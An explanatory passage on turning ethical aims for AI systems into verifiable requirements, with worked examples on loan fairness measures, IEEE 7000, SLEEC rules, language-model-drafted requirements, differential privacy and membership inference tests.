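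The ten interviewees were found mostly through one another, so they cannot represent an industry. One belonged to the researchers' own group and had served as the test interview. But studies with larger samples had similar findings on privacy. The Deng review includes four surveys that compared principles, and practitioners ranked privacy as the most important in all four. Of the 34 practitioners whom Baldassarre and colleagues studied, 20 had encountered privacy in their projects and 13 had encountered fairness. When asked why they cared about trustworthy AI, 27 agreed that they wanted to avoid breaking the law, and 19 agreed that they wanted to keep users or avoid losing business.

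Legal duty seems to explain privacy's advantage better than expertise does. Deng and colleagues cite research in which practitioners often lacked a basic understanding of privacy techniques such as differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person. Companies therefore seem to adopt privacy requirements even when their staff are not especially good at privacy engineering. Privacy may also come up more often because so many projects use personal data.

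Customers can have a similar effect when they do ask. In some studies in the Deng review, work on explainability gained support once customers visibly demanded it. The CSIRO client whose own customers had environmental requirements is a comparable case. Few customers are likely to ask for wellbeing in general, though, and a request for something as specific as lower fertiliser use would already contain much of the requirement.

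An aim may also go unspecified because no team sees it as its responsibility. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* lists modularity, or building a system from separate parts, among four common barriers to responsible AI. The others are perceived neutrality, a lack of power to act, and organisational culture. Suppose one company supplies a language model, another turns it into a tutoring app, and a school decides how pupils use it. Each can specify its own part, but the pupils' wellbeing depends on all three, and none of them may see it as theirs to specify. Deng and colleagues describe similar problems with evidence, since a developer building on another company's model may know little about how that company designed it, and the model's supplier may have no access to data about the app's users. They found relatively little research on such supply chains, and most of the studies they reviewed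 did not focus on generative AI.

### A model of unmeasured work

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, rewarding the measured tasks draws effort away from the unmeasured ones. This can happen even if the worker cares about all of them.

For example, suppose a developer has ten days before a release and divides them between improving accuracy and improving users' wellbeing. The first day spent on either task gives the developer 10 points of satisfaction, the second gives 9, and so on down to 1 for the tenth. With no bonus, the developer gets the most satisfaction by spending five days on each.

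Now the company starts paying for accuracy because it can measure it. If each day of accuracy work earns a bonus worth 4 points, the seventh day on accuracy is worth 4 + 4 = 8 points to the developer, while a fourth day on wellbeing is worth only 7. The developer therefore moves to seven days on accuracy and three on wellbeing. With a bonus of 10 points, even the tenth day on accuracy is worth 11, more than the first day on wellbeing.

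To compare the results for users, suppose the system's value to them is the number of accuracy days multiplied by the number of wellbeing days. A system that completely neglects either aim then has no value to them.

| Bonus per day of accuracy work | Days on accuracy | Days on wellbeing | Value to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The company pays more and its users get less, so the best bonus in this example is zero. Holmström and Milgrom show that a fixed salary can be the best contract when an important task is impossible to measure. Alternatively, the company could measure wellbeing work and pay the same bonus for it, which would bring the developer back to five days on each task. Or it could give the two tasks to different people, so that a bonus for one does not lead anyone to neglect the other. The dedicated responsible AI jobs that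 have appeared since 2023 resemble this arrangement, although companies may have created them for other reasons.

This is a model, not evidence about AI teams. Some of the interviews fit it. For example, one participant in the fairness study said "we don't measure fairness" and that the team's big concern was performance. But neither Boufaied and colleagues nor Baldassarre and colleagues varied how teams were rewarded, so they can't show that rewards caused the neglect.

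The assumption that the tasks compete will also be false in some projects. One participant in the fairness study described a model that kept making mistakes with Black people in Ecuador because its data came from the United States. More representative data would probably have made that model both fairer and more accurate, so a bonus for accuracy on the people it served might have helped. The assumption is more plausible for wellbeing, because checking whether a grass forecast benefits the land requires fieldwork that does little to improve the forecast.

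### Whether ethical requirements are a special case

Some of the Finnish interviewees saw little difference between ethical requirements and other quality requirements. One placed AI ethics among the "ilities", a nickname for qualities such as reliability and usability. If they are right, teams may leave usability as vague as wellbeing, and the vagueness would come from how they write requirements in general.

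None of the interview studies above took a set of industry specifications and counted how many of the usability, performance and ethical requirements state a measure and a threshold. The Deng review could not provide this comparison either, because it excluded studies of general software practice unrelated to AI. There is therefore no base rate against which to judge the claim that ethical aims "often" lack verifiable requirements. Many usability requirements may also be unverifiable, since the 1998 IEEE standard's warning against "good human interface" suggests that engineers were writing such requirements.

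The Finnish companies treated privacy as a duty but largely ignored other ethical aims, such as fairness and wellbeing. Carelessness in writing requirements may well lower the standard of all of them, but it should affect privacy as much as the other aims. It therefore doesn't explain why the companies treated privacy differently, and the most plausible explanation is the law.

Ethical aims may also differ from usability in who asks for them. People who find a product hard to use can complain to the company or stop buying it. A job applicant whom a screening system unfairly rejects is usually not the company's customer and may never learn the system was involved. Deng and colleagues cite a survey in which the American public gave transparency, accountability and privacy higher priority than AI practitioners did. A team that takes its requirements only from paying customers would tend to miss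 such concerns, even if it writes those requirements well.

### Objections to the idea of a gap

Much of this research describes a "gap" between principles and practice that somebody needs to bridge. Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, argue that this metaphor is misleading because it implies that principles and practices are separate, that work moves in a line from one to the other, and that neither changes. In their fieldwork, they found that three startups developed their principles and practices together, in no fixed order, and that the startups' values changed with time and circumstances.

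The fairness interviews give some support for this. Eight of the 26 participants described repeatedly revising fairness requirements as they tested a system and found new problems. A fixed sequence from principle to requirement to test therefore simplifies how these teams work, and a team may understand its own aim properly only after a first attempt to measure it has failed.

However, the three startups were all actively reworking their principles and practices, so one would expect the two to be closely connected there. Larger organisations may differ. *Navigating the responsible AI landscape* (Cools, 2025), which drew on 22 expert interviews about transparency and explainability at the BBC, did describe "a discernible gap".

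A team can close the gap between its values and its practice without having a verifiable requirement. For example, a startup could discuss its values every day and change its product in response, yet have no written condition that an outsider could check. This might not matter much to the founders, but it would matter to a regulator, or to a user who wants to know whether the company has kept its promise.

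Herzog and Blank (2024), in *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap*, call inclusive ethical reflection "key to bridging" that gap. They object to demands for clearly actionable rules, or for guidance from outside ethics experts, when the purpose is to speed up adoption or create trust, because they think this tends to turn ethics into another technical implementation task. The objection also applies to verifiable requirements, because a team can pass a test without thinking about whether it chose the right one. It supports involving more people in choosing the requirement, but the team would still need a way to tell whether it had met that requirement.

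Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, offer a different explanation of why teams leave aims unspecified. They interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems meant to combat human trafficking, in law enforcement, companies, research and survivor support. They argue that apparent gaps between principles and practice arise because institutions and professions lead people to recognise some issues as ethical problems and overlook others. More time or a better bonus would not help a team that has never recognised the harm. Do-Ngoc and Carmel want institutions to create ways for affected communities' knowledge to reach designers and influence what they build. For a trafficking system, that could mean asking survivors what might go wrong before the team settles its requirements.

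## How an aim is turned into a requirement, step by step

A team with the time and authority to specify an ethical aim still has to decide what to write. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan approval system that must ensure applicants are "treated fairly regardless of their financial background". Boufaied and colleagues quote the same requirement and say it leaves developers unsure how to measure or enforce fairness.

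Six steps can turn a sentence like this into a requirement that a tester can check. They combine ordinary requirements practice with ideas from published methods such as IEEE 7000, a standard for addressing ethical concerns during design. No single standard prescribes them in this form.

| Step | What the team starts with | What it produces | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the people affected and the harm or benefit | The aim and a description of the system | A list of groups, each with a specific harm or benefit | The team thinks only of users and customers |
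| 2. Split the aim into sub-goals | That list, the relevant law and expert advice | Several narrower statements | The sub-goals miss part of the aim or are just as vague |
| 3. Decide what each sub-goal binds | The sub-goals | A label for each: output, outcome or process | The team swaps an outcome for an output that is easier to check |
| 4. Choose a measure and threshold | The labelled sub-goals and some data | A fit criterion, meaning the measure and threshold that decide whether the system passes | The measure settles a moral dispute that nobody has discussed |
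| 5. Choose a verification method | The fit criterion | A procedure, with its data, sample size and cost | The team cannot get the data it needs |
| 6. Name an owner | The requirement and its check | A person who must act if the system fails | The owner has no power to delay a release |

A team may have to repeat some steps. For example, it may find at step 4 that a sub-goal has no sensible measure, and go back to step 2 to rewrite it.

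### Who is affected by the loan system

The loan system most directly affects applicants. Some are refused a loan they would have repaid, and others get a loan they can't repay. People who never apply because they expect a refusal are easy to miss, since they don't appear in the lender's data. In their 2022 roadmap, Lu and colleagues advise engineers to collect ethical requirements not only from business owners and users but also from the people the data describe, advocacy groups and concerned members of the public.

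The requirement's wording is also a problem. Taken literally, it would stop the lender from considering an applicant's income or debts, which the lender needs to know to judge whether the applicant can repay. Ramadan and colleagues point out that "financial background" could include income, employment history or place of residence. Any of these can act as a proxy for a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, gender or age, which decision-makers should not normally use to distinguish between people. The team therefore has to ask the requirement's author what they were worried about. Suppose they were worried that the system might wrongly refuse people from one ethnic group more often than people from another.

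### Splitting "treated fairly" into sub-goals

Ramadan and colleagues say that a fairness requirement should specify whom it protects, which characteristics the system should not use, which data the system may use even if the results then differ between groups, and which notion of fairness applies. Their example is a driving test, which may exclude blind applicants. By similar reasoning, the lender could justify using income and existing debts, but would find it harder to justify using a home address.

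Deleting ethnicity from the data is not enough to prevent discrimination. In 2016, Amazon's delivery software left some Black neighbourhoods in the United States out of a free delivery service, even though it did not use customers' ethnicity. Ramadan and colleagues also describe a less obvious case, in which a bank lawfully uses nationality to calculate a money-laundering risk score. If the bank feeds that score into its credit model, nationality can influence who gets a loan. The team therefore has to check how the bank produced each piece of data.

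The team might end up with five sub-goals:

- Applicants' chances of getting a loan do not depend unfairly on their ethnic group.
- The system uses no data that stand in for ethnicity without good reason.
- Refused applicants learn the main reasons.
- Refused applicants can ask a person to reconsider.
- Borrowers do not end up with debts they cannot repay.

A team of only programmers would probably miss some of these. *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026) attributes underspecified and unverifiable fairness requirements to knowledge about fairness being spread across law, ethics and technology. A lawyer, for instance, would know that an American lender that refuses credit must send a notice stating the "principal reasons", a rule described in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

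The sub-goal about debt is an outcome, because borrowers' ability to repay also depends on their jobs, their health and interest rates. Requiring the system to predict defaults with 90% accuracy would be easier to test but would be a poor substitute, because a lender could meet that requirement and still knowingly approve loans for people who were likely to default.

### Two fairness measures that disagree

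The sub-goal about applicants' chances still contains the word "unfairly", so it needs a measure. Two common ones are:

- **Demographic parity.** The lender approves the same share of applicants from each group.
- **Equality of opportunity.** The lender approves the same share of *qualified* applicants from each group. Here, "qualified" means that the applicant would repay.

Suppose the lender tries the system on 2,000 past applicants from groups A and B and knows which of them would repay. These counts are invented:

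| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants who would repay | 600 | 400 |
| Approved, and would repay | 540 | 360 |
| Approved, but would not repay | 40 | 60 |
| All approvals | 580 | 420 |
| Approval rate | 58% | 42% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 90% | 90% |

The system meets equality of opportunity exactly but misses demographic parity by 16 percentage points. To see why, let p be the share of a group who would repay, t the share of those people whom the system approves, and f the share of everyone else whom it approves. Then:

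approval rate = t × p + f × (1 − p)

In both groups, t is 90% and f is 10%. The gap between the approval rates is therefore (0.9 − 0.1) × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.16, or 16 points. A perfect system, with t at 100% and f at 0%, would have a gap of 20 points, so making this system more accurate would make it look less fair by demographic parity.

The lender could close the gap by approving 160 more people from group B, but only 40 of the people it refused in that group would repay, so at least 120 of the new borrowers would default. It could instead approve 160 fewer people from group A, but at least 120 of those 160 would have repaid.

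These costs are an argument for equality of opportunity, which does not require the lender to make loans it expects to fail. However, equality of opportunity takes the repayment figures as given. If people in group B repay less often because they have faced lower pay or worse loan terms, the system passes that disadvantage on, and demographic parity would at least reveal it. Demographic parity is also easier to check because it needs only the approval decisions. Checking equality of opportunity requires knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid, which the lender can only estimate.

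A similar dispute arose in 2016 over COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates differed between groups. Northpointe, its developer, replied that the system was fair because it satisfied two other measures, accuracy equality and predictive parity. Ramadan and colleagues use the case to warn inexperienced developers against treating one formula as a complete definition of fairness.

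### Who has to choose the measure

A developer can calculate both measures with the help of a toolkit such as Fairlearn. But Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025), in *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, point out that such toolkits focus on developing the model, not on working out the requirement. The lender's senior managers should choose between the measures, after taking advice from lawyers and from people in both groups, because the choice determines who gets credit and how much money the lender loses.

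*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) explains that American credit law prohibits disparate treatment, which means basing a credit decision directly on a protected characteristic. The lender therefore could not give group B a lower pass mark. When that paper appeared, the law also covered disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral has an impermissible effect on a protected group.

American court decisions had also suggested comparing only qualified applicants, and *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) found that equality of opportunity closely matches those decisions. But a 2026 rule removed the effects test from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. The rule kept the ban on disparate treatment and the duty to give reasons. Regulation B therefore gives lenders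 less guidance on whether a 16-point gap is acceptable, although the Fair Housing Act also covers home loans.

Suppose the managers choose equality of opportunity. They still need to set a maximum gap, because measured rates vary by chance and it would be unreasonable to require them to be exactly equal. With 600 qualified applicants in one group and 400 in the other, a system whose true approval rate is 90% in both would show a gap of more than 2 points about 30% of the time, and more than 5 points only about 1% of the time. A system that meets the aim would rarely fail a 5-point limit. But a system with a true gap of 5 points would pass about half the time, so the lender may need a larger sample.

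### Choosing checks and owners

Some obvious checks can miss discrimination. For example, a tester could change the ethnicity on an application and see whether the decision changes. This tests what Ramadan and colleagues call individual fairness, under which two people whose data differ only in a protected characteristic get the same decision. But a system that never receives ethnicity will always pass, even if it uses home addresses as a proxy, so someone also has to inspect the inputs for proxies.

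The data may also be unavailable. Neither measure in the loan example works unless the lender knows which group each applicant belongs to. According to Ramadan and colleagues, EU law requires bias audits of high-risk AI systems, but the GDPR discourages and often prohibits collecting the sensitive data an audit would use. They propose testing with synthetic data that reproduce the relevant statistical patterns. That could reveal some design faults, but it would not show how the lender had treated its real applicants.

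After the last step, the loan requirement might look like this. The thresholds and job titles are only examples.

| Sub-goal | Binds | Measure and threshold | Verification method | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair chances of a loan | Output | Approval rates among applicants who would repay differ by at most 5 points | Test on past applications | Head of lending |
| No unjustified proxies | Process | Before release, a reviewer outside the team approves a written reason for using each input | Inspection of the records | Head of data |
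| Reasons for refusal | Output | Every notice lists the factors that lowered the applicant's score most | Analysis of a random sample of notices | Compliance manager |
| Reconsideration by a person | Process | A trained employee answers every appeal within ten working days | Inspection of appeal records | Head of customer service |
| Affordable debts | Outcome | In each group, at most 3% of borrowers miss three payments in the first year | Analysis of repayments after a year | Chief risk officer |

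The owner's work continues after release. *FairSense* (2025) describes how a loan system that satisfies demographic parity at first can become unfair later. If one group defaults more often, its credit scores fall faster, and the system then rejects more of that group's applicants.

### IEEE 7000 and ethical value requirements

IEEE published IEEE 7000 in September 2021 (IEEE, 2021), and ISO/IEC/IEEE adopted it as an international standard the following year. Its use is voluntary. It covers most of the six steps but is strongest on the early ones. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) explain how it works in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™*. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard.

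A team first describes the system and where people will use it. The team and a broad group of stakeholders then answer three questions, each drawn from a moral theory:

- **Utilitarianism.** Which human, social or economic values would the system affect, for better or worse, if many people used it?
- **Virtue ethics.** How would it affect people's character in the long run?
- **Duty ethics.** Which of the team's own principles does it affect that they think society should preserve?

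The team groups the answers into core values, such as privacy, and the more specific qualities that support them, such as informed consent. It uses law and philosophy to fill any gaps, and then executives and stakeholder representatives rank the core values. The team writes an "ethical value requirement" for each pair of value and quality. It identifies what could stop the system from meeting each requirement and designs a control against each threat. A numbered Value Register links every control to the value it supports.

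Some ethical value requirements concern the organisation rather than the software. Spiekermann and Winkler describe a shop whose app lets elderly customers call for help. This feature is useful only if the shop hires enough staff to respond. The loan system's appeals would also need staff.

The standard does not guarantee that its requirements are verifiable. Spiekermann and Winkler's example says that users should be able to consent "in an easy and informed way", with information that is "comprehensible for laypeople". These phrases are as vague as "good human interface". Spiekermann and Winkler say that teams can add testable thresholds, but treat them as optional. A verifiable version could require that at least 90% of a sample of 200 adults without technical training correctly answer four out of five questions about the consent page after two minutes with it.

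The trials suggest that the method makes people think of more values. Across three case studies, each stakeholder named 16 to 19 values on average. Students who studied a telemedicine start-up in Vienna identified 54 ways its platform could violate a value and 63 positive values it could promote. Spiekermann and Winkler also report that the method detects ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development does. A team still has to turn these values and harms into requirements.

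Meeting the people affected can also change which issue seems most important. One group of students read a list of ethical principles and decided that privacy was the main issue for a shop's location-tracking system. Another group visited the shop and spoke to its elderly customers, who cared more about getting help than about privacy. The shop still had legal duties on privacy, which the ranking step is supposed to take into account.

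The method can require a lot from a company. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, said it would bring an "80–85% change" in how one designs a system. He also said he would "definitely use it again". At a telemedicine company that had already fixed its business purpose, managers were less willing to change course.

### Ethical user stories and the Ethical Requirements Stack

Many software teams work in short cycles and write requirements as user stories, which are short statements of who wants what and why. In *The Ethical Requirements Stack*, Agbese, Rousi and Abrahamsson (2026) describe an ethical version of this format. In their example, a user wants "my data anonymized so that my privacy is protected". To help people write such stories, they used ECCOLA, a deck of cards with questions about themes such as transparency, fairness and wellbeing.

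A story for the loan system might be: "As a refused applicant, I want to know the reasons so that I can correct any mistakes." It includes the person and the benefit but no measure. Teams usually add the measure in acceptance criteria, the conditions a story must meet before the team counts it as finished. One criterion might be that the notice arrives within 30 days.

Agbese and colleagues say that ethical user stories capture specific needs well but lack a structure for managing requirements over a whole project. The Ethical Requirements Stack provides one with four layers. In its original description (Agbese, Mohanani and colleagues, 2023, *Ethical Requirements Stack*), each layer belongs to a different level of a company. Executives set broad themes, middle managers break these into large pieces of work called epics, operational units define features, and teams or individuals write stories.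 This gives a natural way to assign owners.

In the 2026 trial, ten researchers applied the Stack to an imaginary fitness app in two workshops of about three hours each. They played the parts of managers, developers and other stakeholders. Their privacy example went through the layers as follows:

| Layer | Requirement, in brief |
|---|---|
| Theme | Comply with the GDPR, including on consent and deletion |
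| Epic | Users can withdraw consent to data collection at any time |
| Feature | User-friendly consent screens with permission controls |
| Story | Users can view, change or delete their data at any time |

The story is much more specific than the theme, and a tester could check that a delete button exists. But it leaves out how soon the data must be deleted and whether the company must also erase its backups. Dividing an aim into smaller pieces doesn't produce a threshold unless someone asks for one. The workshops also stopped before anyone built the app, so they show that people can use the Stack to organise requirements but not that it leads to better software.

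### CSIRO's pattern for verifiable ethical requirements

In their 2021 paper, Lu and colleagues include "verifiable ethical requirements" in a catalogue of patterns, or reusable solutions to common problems. The pattern is for requirements engineers and has four parts:

- specify the verification technique
- require a diverse team
- define the scope of responsibility
- carry out a what-if analysis

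For the loan system, a what-if analysis could ask how the approval rates would change if unemployment doubled.

Lu and colleagues admit that the pattern has a drawback for some intangible requirements, but they rate it as highly relevant to wellbeing and human-centred values, which are among the least tangible aims on their list. The pattern is useful as a checklist for a nearly finished requirement, but it gives less help to someone starting from "benefit the environment". Lu and colleagues cite earlier research as known uses of the pattern, and commercial products for some of their other patterns.

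### SLEEC rules and conflicts between requirements

SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. A SLEEC rule has the form "when *trigger* then *response*", with an optional deadline introduced by "within" and an optional exception introduced by "unless". *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that requires a system that has changed its behaviour to explain the change within two minutes.

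Because the rules have a precise meaning, software can check whether they conflict. Suppose the lender writes two rules:

- when LoanRefused then SendReasons within 30 days
- when FraudSuspected then not SendReasons

If the lender refuses someone it suspects of fraud, it cannot obey both rules. Silva Junior and colleagues would call this a situational conflict because it arises only in some circumstances. They also describe vacuous conflicts, in which triggering one rule always leads to a violation of another. A tool called LEGOS-SLEEC finds both kinds and identifies the rules responsible. The lender could remove the conflict by adding "unless FraudSuspected" to the first rule, but it would still need a lawyer to say whether it may withhold the reasons.

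Silva Junior and colleagues add earlier steps to the method, so that a team starts from stakeholders' values instead of finished rules. The team records values as goals and breaks the goals into tasks, and software then translates both into SLEEC rules. They tried this on a network of body sensors that monitors the health of patients, who can consent to full or partial monitoring. The tool found that if a patient reduced their consent while the system was tracking them outdoors, one rule required the tracking to stop and another required it to continue.

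Two requirements experts and the system's engineer then met to negotiate. The engineer said that stopping the sensors would undermine the system's main function. The three agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it, and they removed the requirement restricting outdoor tracking.

The tool worked as intended, finding a real conflict before anyone used the system. How the three experts resolved it is more troubling. They made the rules consistent by dropping a restriction that protected patients who had reduced their consent, and no patient took part in the session. A patient might have accepted anonymised tracking or wanted the device removed. The evaluation also covered only one case in one session, and Silva Junior and colleagues call it preliminary.

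SLEEC rules suit requirements about individual events, such as sending a notice or answering an appeal. They are less suitable for the approval-rate requirement because it concerns a pattern across thousands of decisions. A rule could require an alert to the head of lending when the gap exceeds 5 points, but another program would have to calculate the gap.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Most useful for | What it leaves to the team | Evidence from trials |
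|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000 | Finding affected people and values, and recording the reasons for each requirement | Whether to set testable thresholds | Several case studies, some carried out by students |
| Ethical user stories | Saying who wants what, and why | Measures, thresholds and tests | The fitness-app workshops, which combined them with the Stack |
| Ethical Requirements Stack | Splitting aims and assigning them to levels of a company | Measures, thresholds and tests | Two workshops with ten researchers |
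| CSIRO pattern | Checking that a requirement names its verification technique and who is responsible | Making intangible aims measurable | Earlier research only |
| SLEEC rules | Stating precise duties and finding conflicts | Whether the rules are right, and statistical aims | One case and one session with three people |

None of these trials compared two methods on the same project or measured whether the finished system treated anyone better, so there is little basis for calling one method the best. The methods do different jobs, and a team could reasonably combine them. For the loan system, it could use the questions from IEEE 7000 to find out who is affected, SLEEC rules for notices and appeals, and a statistical test for approvals. The team would have to choose the measure and threshold itself under any of the methods.

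### Requirements drafted by language models

Finding and splitting ethical aims takes many hours, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. In the fitness-app workshops, the ten researchers produced 249 requirements and ChatGPT produced 620. ChatGPT covered more themes and wrote more of the detailed stories, while the researchers concentrated on themes and epics. Agbese and colleagues counted the requirements by theme and layer, so the totals do not show how many a tester could verify.

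ChatGPT's first answers mixed requirements with user stories and vague suggestions, and the researchers had to tell it to keep to the ethical theme and write requirements that developers could act on. They also had to remove irrelevant or invented requirements. ChatGPT sometimes treated the ECCOLA card on stakeholder analysis as an ethical principle instead of a prompt to work out who was affected. It paid too little attention to stakeholders, and human review did not make up for this because the researchers did the same.

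Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI based Systems*, compared models with people more directly. They interviewed two researchers for 30 to 40 minutes each, one about a Saudi Sign Language translator and the other about a detector of fake Arabic reviews, and obtained 21 ethics requirements. They then gave descriptions of the two systems to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024. In one version, the model answered a single prompt. In the other, four copies of it acted as a requirements engineer, a quality reviewer, an ethics advocate and a documentation assistant, and criticised successive drafts.

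| System | Requirements from the interview | Also found by one model | Also found by four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-language translator | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| Fake-review detector | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 21 | 14 | 14 |

Both versions found two-thirds of the human requirements. The paper's conclusion gives higher figures, 81% for the four agents and 75% for the single model. These figures count every generated requirement that matched a human one, even when several matched the same human requirement.

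The four agents were better than the single model at adding new ideas. They contributed 16 relevant requirements that neither the interviews nor the single model had produced, including an incident response plan and a way for users to opt out. The single model added five.

Some of the omissions were serious. Neither version included the requirement that everyone who contributed data to the sign-language project sign a consent form, or the rule to ignore expressions that mean different things in different Arabic dialects. The single model once suggested that the sign-language data should include women wearing hijabs and niqabs, but did not do so consistently when Yamani and colleagues repeated the prompt. They scored only one run per system, and newer models would probably miss less.

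The four agents also added precise numbers, such as a 72-hour limit for the company to respond to appeals over reviews it had wrongly flagged as fake. A tester can verify that limit, but nobody had asked reviewers or the company whether 72 hours was right. A number like this could easily remain in the final specification because it looks like a decision someone has already made.

Elsewhere the agents left a placeholder, as in a fairness gap of at most "Z %". Yamani and colleagues want engineers and domain experts to replace these placeholders with values, and say that future work should determine when a model should leave one. For an ethical threshold, leaving a placeholder is usually better than supplying a number. A model could write most of the loan requirement in seconds, but the lender's managers would still have to decide how large a gap between the two groups they were willing to defend.

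## Privacy and security requirements and their tests

Engineers have better tests for privacy and security than for most other ethical aims, but a system can pass all of them and later expose someone's data. A team therefore needs to know what each test can miss.

### The privacy techniques CSIRO staff suggested

Sanderson and colleagues report that the CSIRO interviewees suggested four main techniques for protecting privacy: removing identifying information, aggregating data, federated learning and differential privacy. Some teams avoided the problem instead. One had "deliberately worked on data that doesn't have any privacy concerns" because other data was difficult to work with.

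Removing identifiers is the easiest of the four to verify. An inspector can confirm that a table has no columns for names, addresses or account numbers. But a combination of ordinary details can still identify a person. *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019) mentions a dataset of times and locations with the names removed, in which four points were enough to pick out 95% of the people.

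Aggregation rules are also easy to check. A team could require every published total to cover at least five people, and software could enforce this, but totals that meet the rule can still reveal one person's data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's privacy regulators agree on how to apply the GDPR, gives an example in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). A company publishes that it pays its engineers €550,000 a year in total. An internal report shows that there are six engineers, and that the five in one team earn €480,000 between them. Both totals cover at least five people, but anyone who has both can subtract one from the other and learn that the sixth engineer earns €70,000.

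With federated learning, an engineer can check the code and network logs to confirm that no records leave the institutions that hold them. However, the model the institutions train together still depends on those records, so someone who can use it may be able to work out facts about the people in them. One participant, who worked in genomics, said that teams in that field split up the data because it was faster, "[n]ot because it's safer".

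Differential privacy is the only one of the four that sets a mathematical limit on what a result can reveal about any one person.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Take two datasets, D and D′, which are identical except that one of them leaves out one person's records. An algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

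In other words, any result must be almost as likely without the person's records as with them. M can meet this condition only by including some randomness, usually noise added to a calculation. The number ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities can differ, and δ (delta) allows a small exception.

Suppose that δ is zero and that an attacker thinks there is an even chance that Alex's records are in the data. The attacker then sees a result. By the definition, that result is at most e^ε times as likely if Alex is in the data as if Alex is not. Bayes' rule multiplies the attacker's odds by this ratio, so they rise from 1:1 to at most e^ε:1. The attacker's certainty that Alex is in the data can therefore be at most:

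e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

This limit applies even if the attacker already knows everyone else's records. The table shows the limit for three values of ε. The last column shows the typical error (the standard deviation) when the algorithm adds Laplace noise, a standard kind of noise, to a published count, such as the number of patients with a disease.

| ε | Highest possible certainty, starting from even odds | Typical error in a published count |
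|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 14 people |
| 1 | 73% | 1.4 people |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.18 people |

At ε = 8, anyone who rounds the published count to the nearest whole number gets the true count about 98% of the time. A team using this setting could truthfully claim to use differential privacy, so a requirement that names the technique without limiting ε ensures almost no privacy. At ε = 0.1 the protection is strong, but an error of 14 could make a count of 20 patients useless. A CSIRO participant called this trade-off between privacy and utility "the real challenge that we are always dealing with".

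The attacker's highest possible certainty also depends on what they believed beforehand. If they initially think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Alex is in the data, their certainty can rise to at most about 0.3% at ε = 1 and about 75% at ε = 8.

A verifiable requirement also has to specify what ε covers. If a hospital applies ε = 0.1 to each record and a patient has 50 records, the patient's combined ε could be as high as 5, which allows a certainty of 99.3%. ε also adds up over repeated releases, so ten releases at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of 1. The requirement should therefore limit each person's total ε across all releases.

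A differential privacy requirement needs a limit on δ as well as ε. An algorithm that publishes each person's full record with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and nothing else, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, but in a dataset of a million people it would expose about 1,000 of them. Teams therefore usually set δ well below one divided by the number of people in the dataset.

An engineer verifies a claim about ε mainly by analysis, which means checking the mathematical proof and confirming that the code adds the noise the proof assumes. Experiments on the finished system can't establish the claim, because the limit must hold for every possible attack. The limit covers only what an attacker can learn from the hospital's published statistics, so it doesn't protect against a thief who copies the original database.

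### Membership inference tests

Most AI models do not come with a proof of differential privacy, so testers attack them to see what information they leak. In a membership inference attack, the tester tries to work out whether a particular record was in the model's training data. That fact alone can be sensitive. If a model was trained on scans of cancer patients, for example, learning that someone's scan was among them would reveal that the person had cancer.

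A typical test has three steps:

1. The tester collects records that the developer used for training (members) and similar records that the developer did not use (non-members).
2. The tester runs each record through the model and calculates a score. For a language model, this might be how probable the model makes the text, because models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have trained on.
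3. The tester guesses "member" whenever the score is above a threshold, then counts how many guesses were right.

Researchers often summarise the result as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of these attacks on OLMo 2, a family of language models with published training data. The best attacks had an average AUC of only 0.68. One of them, Zlib, is also among the simplest and compares the probability the model assigns to a text with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Zlib averaged 0.59 on text from the first stage of training and 0.78 on text from the middle stage, which included curated maths problems. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of data,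 because the maths problems were much easier to detect than other text. Some training data can therefore be at higher risk than a low average suggests.

The choice of non-members can change the result even more. Several earlier benchmarks used text from before 2017 as members and text from after 2023 as non-members. An attack could tell these apart by the topics and vocabulary of different years, even if the model had retained nothing from its training. Shi and colleagues matched the two groups on wording and, where they could, on date and quality. They checked the match with a simple program that used only the words, not the model, and it did no better than guessing. When they deliberately mismatched the groups, AUCs shifted by up to 0.42, more than twice the best attack's advantage over guessing.

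A requirement such as "AUC below 0.6" therefore needs sound rules for choosing the comparison data. Without them, a developer could pass or fail depending on which non-members the tester picked.

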